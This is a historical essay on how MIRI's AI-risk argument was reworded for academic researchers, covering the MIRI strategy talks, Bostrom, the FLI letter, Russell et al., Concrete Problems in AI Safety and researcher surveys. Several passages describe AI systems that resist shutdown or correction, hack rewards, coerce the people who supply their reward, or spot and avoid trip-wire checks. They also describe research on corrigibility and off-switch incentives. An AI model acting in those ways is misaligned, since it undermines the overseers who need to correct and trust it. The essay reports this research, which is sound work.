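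In Open Philanthropy's edited transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said he was looking for people to do research and was not much concerned with people who might influence others. He had little hope of approaching an AI project 30 years later with results that would make its system safe, because he thought its builders would have to design for safety from the start.

Muehlhauser had other reasons for MIRI's turn to mathematics at the beginning of 2013. He thought nobody else would do the technical work, and he expected to learn about strategy by attempting it. He also thought that technical problems attracted "higher-g thinkers" (*g* is psychologists' term for general intelligence), and that academics took much more interest in technical research than in strategy research, on questions such as when advanced AI might arrive and how people should prepare. A LessWrong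 commenter pressed him on this last reason, but saw no argument that academic interest in the mathematics would do as much good as academic interest in strategy, and so did not think it mattered much which was easier to get.

Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with Steinhardt's colleagues, who worked on AI, and less with whichever academics would pay attention. He thought the problem was far too hard for a team that Yudkowsky trained personally, and that it needed a whole field of brilliant academics, like the one in string theory. The criticism puzzled Muehlhauser, who saw engaging academia as a large part of his daily work.

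Yudkowsky was the main skeptic. He could not picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had learned how to build a dangerous one five years earlier. He also said that much of his strategy came from the experience of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promoted nanotechnology and that he thought had tried and failed to engage academics. Amodei thought Foresight's people were wrong on the technical questions, and said that nothing they had done on energy-saving computers had convinced him. If academics ignored Foresight because its claims did not hold up, its failure is weak evidence of how academics treat sound work from outsiders.

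### Choosing problems for an audience

MIRI had already adapted its research to its audience in one respect. Its best-known problem at the time was the "Löbian obstacle", which concerns an AI that rewrites itself and needs to trust the new version. A consistent, sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI that acts only on proofs has trouble showing that a successor using the same rules will reason soundly.

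Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI worked on this problem because the group considered it a real obstacle to safe AI. Yudkowsky said that it might never come up in an actual system. MIRI valued the problem because it was well defined enough for other people to work on and led to the larger question of how a system reasons about itself. Steinhardt had heard Yudkowsky say this several times and misunderstood it each time. Other computer scientists could easily have made the same mistake, and then dismissed MIRI because the main problem it worked on seemed to have little to do with AI.

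Amodei suggested that MIRI explain in ordinary English what a problem was and why it mattered. He thought capable researchers would then work out the formal version themselves. Yudkowsky expected to have to do 50 to 80 percent of the work before anyone else would take up a problem. Steinhardt agreed that doing this work first would attract more people, since they could get a paper with much less effort.

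Yudkowsky then asked for an example of an AI that can modify itself but has no reason to remove its own shutdown button. Steinhardt proposed a program that checks a certain input at regular intervals and stops if the input is ever a one. Yudkowsky found this uninteresting because an AI trying to finish its task could build a new machine without that feature, or put its hand in front of the button. Steinhardt said he got worried when Yudkowsky talked about a "rational agent", because the phrase carried many assumptions about what AI would look like. Yudkowsky replied that the assumptions were very mainstream.

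It took several more attempts before Steinhardt thought he understood the problem, so Yudkowsky was right that a plain description would not be enough, even for a sympathetic computer scientist in the same room. Once the misunderstanding was gone, Steinhardt agreed that the problem was important but still said it was the wrong one to work on now, because it depended on other unsolved problems.

### Inferential distance and cultural distance

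In January Muehlhauser said that "inferential distance" was keeping researchers away. LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* defines the term as the number of steps or concepts that two people need to share before one can get a point across to the other. For example, a physicist who has never heard of evolution can follow the evidence for it quite easily, because they already know what counts as scientific evidence. Someone without that background needs several other lessons first. Yudkowsky had argued in a 2007 essay that people routinely underestimate how many such lessons are needed.

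Muehlhauser described his conversations with AI researchers in the transcript that MIRI published. A researcher would tell him that human-level AI was 300 years away, but would not have read MIRI's article on forecasting AI when he asked. He would suggest measuring progress per hour of skilled research instead of per year, then asking how fast the number of those hours was growing, which the researcher would never have considered. Others told him that nobody could put a probability on such a thing. He would reply that they already bet on the future whenever they paid into a retirement account. Muehlhauser concluded that these people had never looked into the question and did not want to spend time on it, not that they had studied his arguments and rejected them.

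Steinhardt thought that cultural distance and poor communication were probably bigger problems. He also defended the researchers, saying that even the best forecasters have been terrible at predicting the distant future, so academics do better to identify the next challenge and work on it. He added that people who know how fast their own field moves have little reason to expect MIRI to have better information. Muehlhauser objected that someone who thinks AI is more than 150 years away should perhaps work on biosecurity instead. Steinhardt eventually granted that some estimate of when AI will arrive should affect which subfield a person enters, but he still thought it should have little effect on the problems they choose there.

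If researchers lack some of the steps, MIRI has to teach them those steps, as Yudkowsky's very long series of essays was meant to do. If the style and examples put researchers off, MIRI can change those. Neither remedy works on a researcher who knows the steps but thinks some are false, as Steinhardt did.

Steinhardt said that much of Yudkowsky's writing was not very clear or concise, and that it was better at "evangelizing for a particular view". Muehlhauser had once raised the subject with Yudkowsky and found that they meant different things by clarity. Muehlhauser wanted readers to have a well-organized map of the concepts, while Yudkowsky wanted them to feel deeply that a conclusion was true, and gave the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics as an example. Steinhardt granted that Yudkowsky's approach had brought a lot of people to LessWrong, but thought Muehlhauser's drier,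 skimmable posts would do better with academics.

### "Trustworthy autonomous programs"

Steinhardt also suggested an argument that doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or superhuman AI. To persuade a researcher, he would begin with the bad results of poorly engineered systems. He would then point out that autonomous systems are becoming more common, that people increasingly rely on them, and that if this continues, someone has to work out how to avoid unacceptable software errors.

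Muehlhauser answered that he had already written a similar draft called "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people were not excited about it because they thought it would lead researchers to work on things that were "barely valuable at all".

He thought the draft might steer people toward program analysis, which checks what a program can do, and program synthesis, which automatically generates programs from a description of what they should do. He thought synthesis was perhaps more likely to be useful than MIRI's work on decision theory, and Steinhardt agreed. Muehlhauser's model was seL4, a small operating-system core that the computer scientist Gerwin Klein had worked to verify mathematically. A future AI might have a similar decision-making core, perhaps a few orders of magnitude larger, surrounded by unverified parts for vision and movement.

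Steinhardt then said that specialists in program analysis were already fairly good at proving that a program met a formal requirement, but that it was much harder to write a formal requirement that matched what people intuitively wanted. Few people tried, he said, because nobody saw a good approach. He thought a good way to measure progress would help, since researchers tend to work on what they can evaluate. The problem he described was a modest version of the fourth step in the original argument, the difficulty of specifying human values, and he described it without invoking superintelligence, so at least that part of the argument could survive the change of framing.

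The third step, about an AI that resists correction, is weaker. Muehlhauser thought that a strongly self-improving AI was a different kind of problem from a self-driving car, because people could not repeatedly test the AI, turn it off and adjust it. Steinhardt preferred to think of a sliding scale from the systems of the time to those of a few decades later, but he admitted that work at the easy end might prove entirely different in character from work at the hard end. If so, a researcher who came to the subject through ordinary software errors could spend a career on safety and never work on the problem that worried MIRI.

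MIRI's workshops had given Muehlhauser a more immediate reason for concern. Mathematicians who treated the problems as interesting puzzles could "work all day" on something very close to what MIRI cared about, he said, and produce nothing of use for Friendly AI. People who kept asking how an AI would use the result made by far the most new progress. MIRI decided what counted as progress, so an outsider might have judged the work differently. But if Muehlhauser was right, neutral wording could attract enough people to fill a workshop, and he would still have to get them to care about Friendly AI.

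Steinhardt expected less trouble of this kind with program synthesis, since most people can see how it relates to safety. He said he didn't know how to convince AI researchers that decision theory was relevant, "because I don't think it's likely to be relevant".

### Hiding a belief and not having one

Steinhardt did not object to the mission statement on MIRI's website, but among the first things he saw after it were the orthogonality thesis and something else he disagreed with. He told Muehlhauser that people did not need to accept MIRI's uncommon views about self-improving AI to see the case for serious work on safety. He used himself as an example, since he did not hold all of those views but still thought the problem was "really important".

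Besides his doubts about the website, he did not think it was obvious that anyone needed to prove systems safe. In October he had said that self-modification was quite possibly the wrong way to think about AI, then softened this to say it was one useful way among several. He thought that classical decision theory, in which agents maximize expected utility, was a bad framework for AI. He and Amodei also found one of Yudkowsky's standard examples implausible. In it, an AI learns to make people happy by making them smile, then grows powerful enough to cover the universe with smiley faces.

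It is less clear how much of the orthogonality thesis Steinhardt rejected. In October, Amodei said he was pretty sure Steinhardt accepted that an AI devoted to making paperclips was logically possible. He expected the whole field to accept this if someone put it that way. Steinhardt may have been objecting to a stronger claim in January, or Amodei may have been wrong about him.

Either way, if Steinhardt wrote about AI safety without mentioning these premises, he would not be hiding anything. Muehlhauser, however, did believe in self-improving superintelligence, and he agreed that most researchers would find his unused draft more compelling than an attempt to convince them of it. Had he published the draft, he would have left out much of his own reason for worrying. But it would have been more than a cover story, because he also thought program synthesis was valuable in its own right, and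 he imagined MIRI telling researchers which problems it had chosen to specialize in. Two people could thus publish the same paragraph about unreliable software when only one of them was leaving out a belief. Readers judging the papers and open letters that followed would need to know what each author had said elsewhere.

Karnofsky also supported the work without the usual premises. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, recorded on 16 January 2014, he called existential risks a great opportunity for donors because there was not nearly enough funding. He had no patience with people who thought the size of the future settled the matter and had never checked who was already working on what.

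Muehlhauser had a similar suspicion about AI scientists. He kept meeting some who thought human-level AI was feasible within 50 years and would transform the world, yet wrote as if they were pretty confident that making it safe would be straightforward. He could not tell whether they believed this or were telling the public whatever best served their funding and status. Steinhardt allowed that career interests might play a part, but he also suggested more innocent explanations, such as that the scientists might not be used to thinking about how things go wrong, or might simply assume they would not do anything stupid.

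### A forum away from LessWrong

MIRI also moved its researchers' technical discussions to a new website it had set up, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. After several months of private use, it opened the site to the public on 18 March 2015 (MIRI, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). Many of the early users had written about the same subjects on LessWrong or in a closed email group on decision theory.

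The forum's welcome post, *Welcome, new contributors!*, called the subject "value alignment". It listed futurism, existential risks, effective altruism and human rationality as off-topic unless applied directly to a more relevant area. To explain why the work mattered, it referred readers to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a letter on research priorities from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn had helped found. It did not refer them to Yudkowsky's essays. The post still expressed the original worry, saying that MIRI wanted foundations that would hold even for machines that were more capable than their developers and could modify themselves.

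General advances in AI and machine learning were also off-topic. The forum separated MIRI's research from LessWrong's other interests, but did little to bring it closer to the working AI researchers whom Karnofsky had urged MIRI to meet.

The welcome post said the new site was needed for focus and for high-quality mathematical collaboration that, unlike an email group, would be open to newcomers. These are good reasons and would have applied even if everyone had admired LessWrong, but some people did not, partly because of one deleted post.

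In July 2010 a LessWrong user named Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years. The idea became known as "Roko's basilisk", and the ban drew far more attention to it than the post had. Many people concluded that LessWrong's members lived in fear of it. Yudkowsky later said that he had not believed the argument and had wanted to stop people from developing a version that worked. Journalists were still writing about the episode in 2014, so a logician with a new theorem had an obvious reason to prefer posting it on a different website.

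The separation was not very strict, though. MIRI announced the forum on LessWrong itself, in *New forum for MIRI research*, and invited questions there.

MIRI also still relied on LessWrong and Yudkowsky's fiction to find people. In a 2013 LessWrong thread, *MIRI strategy*, a reader asked why it had no short, non-technical pamphlet to persuade people that AI was dangerous. Muehlhauser replied that MIRI had once tried a four-page pamphlet and "it accomplished nothing". He said, there and elsewhere that year, that direct appeals had mostly drawn the wrong people, whereas the essays and the Harry Potter fan fiction drew people much more likely to do something useful.

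Another reply on MIRI's behalf included a guess that winning five converts would take about 1,000 pamphlets on wells in Africa, but about 100,000 on self-improving AI. Giving the fan fiction to leading universities and technology companies, which MIRI was already doing, seemed to cost less for each useful person it brought in. Around that time, Muehlhauser said the fan fiction was the most common answer when he asked new donors and workshop participants how they had found MIRI.

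So a professor might first hear of MIRI through a paper on logic, and a student in the same department through Harry Potter fan fiction. One commenter in the thread thought MIRI needed both of them. The fan fiction had reached some younger researchers, who were doing MIRI-style work as a hobby alongside a PhD on another topic. The commenter thought they could do this work openly without ruining their careers only if senior people supported them.

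A participant who claimed to be a researcher in general AI thought MIRI was worrying about the wrong audience. The participant wrote that most such researchers already accepted that intelligence does not guarantee morality and that a powerful self-modifying AI could be dangerous. They disagreed with MIRI about how likely that was, and they wanted a technical argument. The participant added that several had proposed safer designs, and asked why MIRI had never engaged with them. Kaj Sotala replied that a survey he had co-written on proposals for handling AI risk commented briefly on many of them. The participant thanked him and said they were presumably part of the survey's intended audience but had not known it existed.

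## What did the texts written for AI researchers keep, reword and leave out?

Muehlhauser did not use his draft on "trustworthy autonomous programs", but other people soon wrote about AI risk for the researchers he had in mind. Bostrom made the original argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014). In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark gave examples of that research in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which *AI Magazine* had printed in 2015. Amodei, Olah and colleagues then set out five problems for people who build machine-learning systems, which learn from data or by trial and error, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).

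Bostrom kept all four steps of the original argument: the intelligence explosion, the orthogonality thesis, convergent instrumental goals and the difficulty of specifying human values. The texts that followed kept the difficulty of specifying values, but either treated the intelligence explosion as an open question or left it out. Both research papers still cite MIRI several times.

| Text | Steps of the original argument | New terms | Extreme scenarios | References to MIRI, Yudkowsky or LessWrong |
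|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | All four | "Intelligence explosion", "superintelligence", "control problem" | The subject of the book | Several |
| Open letter | Only the wish that AI should do what people want | "Robust and beneficial" | No mention beyond "potential pitfalls" | None |
| Russell and colleagues | Convergent goals and specifying values; the explosion as an open question | "Aligning" values, "corrigible" systems | Worth researching unless the chance is negligible | 8 of 85 |
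| Amodei and colleagues | Specifying values; traces of convergent goals | "Accidents", "reward hacking" | Unnecessary, and likely to lead to speculation | 7 of 170 |

These texts and the organizations behind them put distance between AI risk and its origins in six ways:

- Name: an organization takes a more neutral title, as the Singularity Institute did in 2013.
- Vocabulary: writers replace terms with unwelcome associations, such as "singularity" and "Friendly AI".
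- Spokesperson: people with academic posts make the case instead of self-taught writers and known transhumanists.
- Venue: the case moves from mailing lists, blogs and Summits to university presses, journals and professional conferences.
- Citation: writers cite the original circle less, or credit its ideas to more respectable sources.
- Premise: writers drop a step of the argument and give another reason for doing the research.

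Dropping a premise changes the argument. The other five kinds leave it intact, although readers may no longer recognize where it came from.

### Bostrom's move to Oxford

Bostrom, like Yudkowsky, came out of the transhumanist movement. According to Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile, *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), he found the Extropians' discussion group in 1996, while he was a graduate student at the London School of Economics. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, then wrote approachable statements of transhumanist values and gave interviews to the BBC. His PhD dissertation centered on the Doomsday Argument, which uses probability theory to estimate how long humanity will last. His advisers respected him but rarely agreed with his conclusions.

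The main readers of Nick Bostrom's first paper on superintelligence, in the 1990s, were other transhumanists. In 2002 he introduced the idea of "existential risk", a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. That paper appeared in a journal that had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Three years later he used money from James Martin, a futurist and technology millionaire, to found the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where he continued to work on largely the same subject.

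He was open about his ties to transhumanism. He told Khatchadourian, "My background is transhumanism", and wore an ankle band with the contact details of Alcor, the cryonics organization he had joined.

*Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a book about existential risks, with other chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology. The AI chapter kept growing until Bostrom moved it to a separate file. Khatchadourian thought Bostrom's contribution was to apply the rigor of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academia, and did not consider the book deeply original. Goertzel (2015), the Singularity Institute's former director of research, also found most of the themes familiar and compared Bostrom's thinking with Yudkowsky's.

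Bostrom thought the subject needed this treatment because it had traditionally belonged to "cranks". He told Khatchadourian that academics had stayed away because they did not want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot type of things". His examples of cranks were the popular media, science fiction and retired physicists who write popular books, and he did not mention the Singularity Institute.

In 2015 Bostrom, who had written the fullest version of the argument, gave a milder one to a hall full of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London. He began by assuring them that it would be tragic if people never developed machine intelligence to its full capacity. Khatchadourian noticed that Bostrom avoided talk of existential risk, though he still pressed his audience to consider the danger of building AI without thinking about its ethical design. Bostrom feared that the new interest in near-term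 problems such as privacy and driverless cars would "swallow up" the longer-term concerns, but thought it might also build bridges to other communities.

By then, the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute. Khatchadourian wrote that the people weighing in "were no longer just former Extropians", and that their credentials made Bostrom's ideas look more respectable.

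Tallinn was already a donor to the Singularity Institute when he co-founded the Cambridge center and the Future of Life Institute. He had also co-founded the medical company run by Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's former president. A professor who distrusted the Singularity Institute might trust Rees without knowing that a Singularity Institute donor had helped set up his center.

### Who went to Puerto Rico

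The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. The institute's *AI conference* (2015) describes the aim as finding research that could increase the benefits of AI while avoiding "pitfalls". The organizers kept the media out and let nobody repeat what a speaker had said without permission. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that the guests did not usually share a room, and that someone had advised him to put Valium in their drinks to prevent fistfights.

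The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists 77 participants. They included Stuart Russell and Thomas Dietterich, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body. Tom Mitchell, who had founded Carnegie Mellon's machine-learning department, also attended, as did Richard Sutton, who had co-written the textbook on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Ilya Sutskever came from Google, and all three founders of DeepMind attended. The other guests included Elon Musk, economists and lawyers.

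The old circle also attended. MIRI's group was Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Katja Grace. Vassar, Robin Hanson, a former president of Singularity University and Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay had helped make "singularity" famous, were there too, as were six people from Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The organizers do not seem to have been trying to hide the subject's origins from the professors.

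The biographies on the list were worded more carefully than the invitations. Yudkowsky's described him as "internationally recognized by the academic community" for his part in founding Friendly AI research, and named the universities whose researchers had attended workshops on his ideas. It mentioned that he promoted "applied rationality", but neither it nor any other biography mentioned LessWrong. None of them, including Bostrom's, used the word "transhumanist". János Kramár's listed a 2010 visiting fellowship at "the forerunner" of MIRI without naming the Singularity Institute, although Vassar's did name it. Participants may have written these entries themselves, so the entries are better evidence of how people wanted to appear than of any policy by the organizers.

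Russell and colleagues wrote that Kramár had also made one of the two major contributions to the first draft of the research priorities, and they thanked Muehlhauser for feedback. Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. People from the original circle and from that institute thus helped write the document, which listed Russell as first author.

The open letter circulated at the conference (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015) and later collected more than 8,000 signatures. Musk pledged $10 million for research grants. A grant from the Future of Life Institute's program later supported Paul Christiano's work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The institute held a second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, where all three founders of the Cambridge center spoke or sat on panels (CSER, 2017).

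### New words for old ideas

Bostrom explains in his first chapter that he avoids the word "singularity" because people had used it in many different senses and it had gathered an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings and connotations had nothing to do with his argument, so he chose more precise terms.

He was giving two reasons, one about clarity and one about reputation. The first is credible, because Yudkowsky had complained about the same confusion since 2000. Bostrom's replacement term was not new. *Reducing long-term catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2010) had already described the Singularity Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", and it mentioned "the Singularity" only as a name that later authors had given to I. J. Good's idea. The institute was already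 using the clearer term in its papers while it still had "Singularity" in its name.

Bostrom kept some of the material he was disowning. His chapter opens with growth curves and cites Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Farming made doubling about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 140 times faster again. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Kurzweil's readers would find this argument familiar. But Bostrom says he places little weight on the pattern, and that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously need not rely on fitting curves.

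Russell and colleagues kept the old terms "Singularity" and "Friendly" out of their own prose. "Singularity" appears only in their references, in two titles and in the name of the 2007 Summit, and "Friendly" appears only in the title of an article by Tegmark. Where Yudkowsky would have written about Friendly AI, they wrote about "aligning" the values of powerful AI systems with people's own. They put "aligning" in quotation marks, presumably because it was unfamiliar in this sense, and cited two MIRI reports on the problem.

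They also adopted "corrigible", which describes an AI that does not resist when people try to shut it down or change it. The word came from a paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford institute. A computer scientist who picked up the new vocabulary from Russell was therefore using some of MIRI's terms.

Amodei and colleagues used a plainer word, "accidents", for unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. Engineers have always had to prevent accidents, and people can support that work without having an opinion about superhuman machines.

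### What happened to the four steps

The open letter contains the least of the original argument. It describes the benefits AI might bring, including an end to disease and poverty, and recommends research on avoiding "potential pitfalls". It does not mention superintelligence or human extinction, so someone who had never heard of an intelligence explosion, or who thought the idea absurd, could sign it in good conscience.

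The accompanying paper, by Russell and colleagues, contains much more. It begins with short-term questions, such as how automation affects jobs and who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. The second half, on long-term research, presents the original argument under the same four headings the paper uses for short-term computer science: verification, validity, security and control. Readers therefore encounter familiar problems such as bugs and hacking before superintelligence. Steinhardt had recommended this order to Muehlhauser in 2014.

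The paper treats the difficulty of specifying human values as a problem of validity. A proof that a program is correct has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behavior satisfies ψ". The program can still do harm if φ is false or if ψ is not what people wanted. In the paper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can meet the requirement perfectly by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. No proof can show that ψ is the right requirement, because there is no formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. The paper then applies the point to very capable systems, and notes that even writing a body of law as a formal goal is far beyond anyone's ability.

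Russell and colleagues keep the idea of convergent instrumental goals almost unchanged in their section on control. They cover both gaining resources and self-preservation, which becomes a problem when people want to deactivate or repurpose a system. They include MIRI's Löbian obstacle in the section on verification.

The texts never state the orthogonality thesis, though they rely on something like it. If a sufficiently intelligent machine came to share human values by itself, nobody would need to research how to give it those values.

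Russell and colleagues discuss the intelligence explosion last, and they do so by quoting others. They quote a 2009 report from an AAAI panel, which recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but recommended more research. Their most alarming passage, about superintelligences that "would threaten humanity", is quoted from a white paper for Stanford's One-Hundred Year Study of Artificial Intelligence. By quoting the AAAI and Stanford, they could raise the extreme scenario without asking readers to trust the Singularity Institute.

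They also made a weaker claim about the chance of human-level AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon had argued for a substantial chance of it before 2100. Russell and colleagues claimed only that few researchers would confidently call the chance negligible. They pointed out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In their view, even a small chance justified a modest investment in research, just as the small chance of a fire justifies home insurance. This claim is much easier to accept than the original, but on its own it doesn't support Yudkowsky's conclusion, which was roughly that AI is the most important problem in the world.

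Amodei and colleagues removed the extreme scenario. They wrote that a productive discussion of accidents need not invoke superintelligent agents with the wrong goals, and that invoking them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They cited two critics of Bostrom in support. Two of the six authors, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, had held similar views when they argued with Yudkowsky in 2013.

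"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no messes, it may disable its own vision. If its designers judge its work by how much bleach it uses, it may pour bleach down the drain. Yudkowsky had also warned of systems that meet their stated goals in ways their designers did not intend, but with a cleaning robot the result is a dirty office, and a graduate student can reproduce the failure in a simulation and test a remedy.

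The authors call this "reward hacking". The other four problems they list are avoiding side effects, supervising a system whose work takes a lot of time or money to check, exploring safely, and handling conditions that differ from those in training.

Side effects show how they turned a philosophical worry into something a researcher could measure. A robot with the sole task of moving a box may knock over a vase that stands in its way, because nothing in its goal protects the vase. Amodei and colleagues consider several remedies and explain what is wrong with each:

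- The designer could penalize any difference between the present state of the world and its starting state. The robot would then try to prevent all change, including changes made by other people.
- The designer could compare the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box.
- The designer could penalize "empowerment", which measures how much information the robot's possible actions carry about what happens next. A robot that can only press or not press a button has at most one bit of it, even if the button cuts off power to a million homes.

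The penalty on empowerment is aimed at a capable AI's tendency to gain influence over its surroundings, which Omohundro and Bostrom had described in grander terms. Amodei and colleagues state the original worry more directly elsewhere in the paper, where they point out that if a person supplies an agent's reward, the agent has an incentive to "coerce or harm" that person to get more of it. They suggest "trip wires", deliberate weak points that would reveal a cheating system, but add that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trap and avoid it while doing less obvious harm.

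"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not discuss an intelligence explosion, so it gives another reason to start work early. It predicts that machine learning will soon control industrial processes and health systems, where even small accidents could make people lose trust in the technology. It says the risk of larger accidents is harder to gauge, but considers it prudent to develop methods that will still work as systems become more powerful. If such methods do keep working, the researchers who develop them could help reduce the danger from an intelligence explosion without believing that one will happen.

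Russell took a position between Bostrom's and theirs. He was willing to talk about superintelligence in public. In 2015 he told Khatchadourian that Bostrom and others had listed problems it might bring, and that as far as he knew, no one had proved "why those are not real". But the technical papers from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he founded at Berkeley in 2016, were about small formal models.

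In one of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues examine when a robot would let a person switch it off. Suppose the robot is unsure whether people want it to take an action. It estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to them and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, and a person allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, the average is 6, because the bad cases count as zero. So the robot does better by leaving its off switch working. This incentive disappears if the robot is certain about what people want, and weakens if the person often chooses badly.

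The original argument included the claim that a capable AI will resist shutdown. The paper answers that claim in terms familiar to economists and AI researchers, and its calculation does not depend on how intelligent the robot is or how quickly it became intelligent.

### Who cited MIRI

MIRI's researchers wrote or co-wrote eight of the 85 references in Russell and colleagues' paper. MIRI published six of these itself as reports, and the other two are papers for AAAI workshops. Russell and colleagues also name MIRI in their main text, as a group whose approach others might extend or criticize. Another reference, to Omohundro's talk on self-improving AI, lists the Singularity Summit as the venue.

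Soares is an author of seven of the eight, and Yudkowsky of two. His two are technical papers with several authors, one on cooperation between programs and the other on corrigibility. The list includes none of the essays and chapters in which he had argued that AI was dangerous. Russell and colleagues mostly cite Good, Vinge, Omohundro, Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers on the danger itself. These are fair choices, since Good described the intelligence explosion decades before Yudkowsky did. But a reader who followed the references would see MIRI as a group of mathematicians, and might never learn how much of the case for worrying had come from its founder.

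Amodei and colleagues cite MIRI less and Yudkowsky's original argument more. Five of their 170 references are MIRI papers, and another is Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. They cite that chapter and Bostrom's book in their opening paragraph, for concerns about powerful AI.

The seventh is Armstrong's 2012 LessWrong post asking for help with the mathematics of "reduced impact". Amodei and colleagues credit it with an informal discussion of side effects, so one of their five problems has a direct precursor on the forum. Their reference gives the post's title and year but not the website, although the entries for Christiano's and Steinhardt's blogs include web addresses. They may have left it out from embarrassment, but carelessness is equally possible, since the entry for a blog post by Neil Lawrence, one of Bostrom's critics, has no address either.

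Seven references out of 170 is about 4%, a low share that is natural for a paper that mainly reviews machine learning. Surprisingly, though, when Amodei and colleagues discuss agents that block a human from shutting them down, they cite Russell's group and a paper by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind but not the MIRI paper on corrigibility. Russell and his co-authors had used that paper for the same problem a year earlier. Amodei and colleagues almost certainly knew of MIRI's work, since Christiano had attended its workshop in November 2012 and they thank Jessica Taylor of MIRI for helpful discussions.

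The older sources still appeared in later work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recommends Good's article, Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Bostrom's paper on the superintelligent will as further reading. It also discusses MIRI's 2014 research agenda and the research priorities from Puerto Rico as related agendas, and it uses the word "existential" in its title.

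In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community". They credited MIRI with studying some of the same problems, "albeit at a more philosophical level", and wrote that the futurists had not focused much on modern machine learning. That was accurate, and Karnofsky had made a similar complaint in 2013. The heading was less fair, because the MIRI papers they cited were mathematics and the Future of Humanity Institute was part of Oxford University. Bostrom, who had run the institute for ten years, had told Khatchadourian that "Futurists are a certain type", one that academics did not want to be confused with, but the paper still classed his institute as futurist.

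## Did distancing make AI researchers take the risk more seriously?

AI researchers took the problem more seriously after advocates changed how they presented it, but it is hard to show that the new presentation was the reason. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of machine-learning researchers who thought Stuart Russell's version of the argument described an important problem rose from 39% to 58%, while their median estimate of the chance of advanced AI causing an outcome as bad as human extinction stayed at 5%. MIRI, which changed its name but argued largely as before, seems to have gained much less respect than the subject did.

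### Surveys of AI researchers

Nobody ran a good survey before the distancing began. The closest is a short questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050, and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later. But only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, as Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*.

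The useful evidence therefore starts in May and June 2016, when *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference had already had some effect. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Katja Grace had gone to the Puerto Rico conference with MIRI's group. The team left the survey's subject out of the invitation to avoid attracting people with strong opinions.

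Respondents read a short excerpt in which Russell dismissed "spooky emergent consciousness". He based his concern about AI on two steps of the original argument, the difficulty of specifying human values and convergent instrumental goals, and left out the intelligence explosion and the Singularity Institute's vocabulary. In 2016, 30% of respondents said the problem he described was not real or not important, and only 8% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

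Grace's research group repeated almost all of the questions for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked them again in fall 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contacting researchers who had published in six conferences and journals instead of two.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
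| Russell's problem is very important, or among the field's most important | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Year with even odds that machines can do every task better than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of such an outcome | 9% | 14% | 9% |

One answer reads "an important problem" in the published 2016 results but "a very important problem" in the later ones, so the 39% may not be strictly comparable. The rise is still large, and answers to the question about safety research show much the same pattern.

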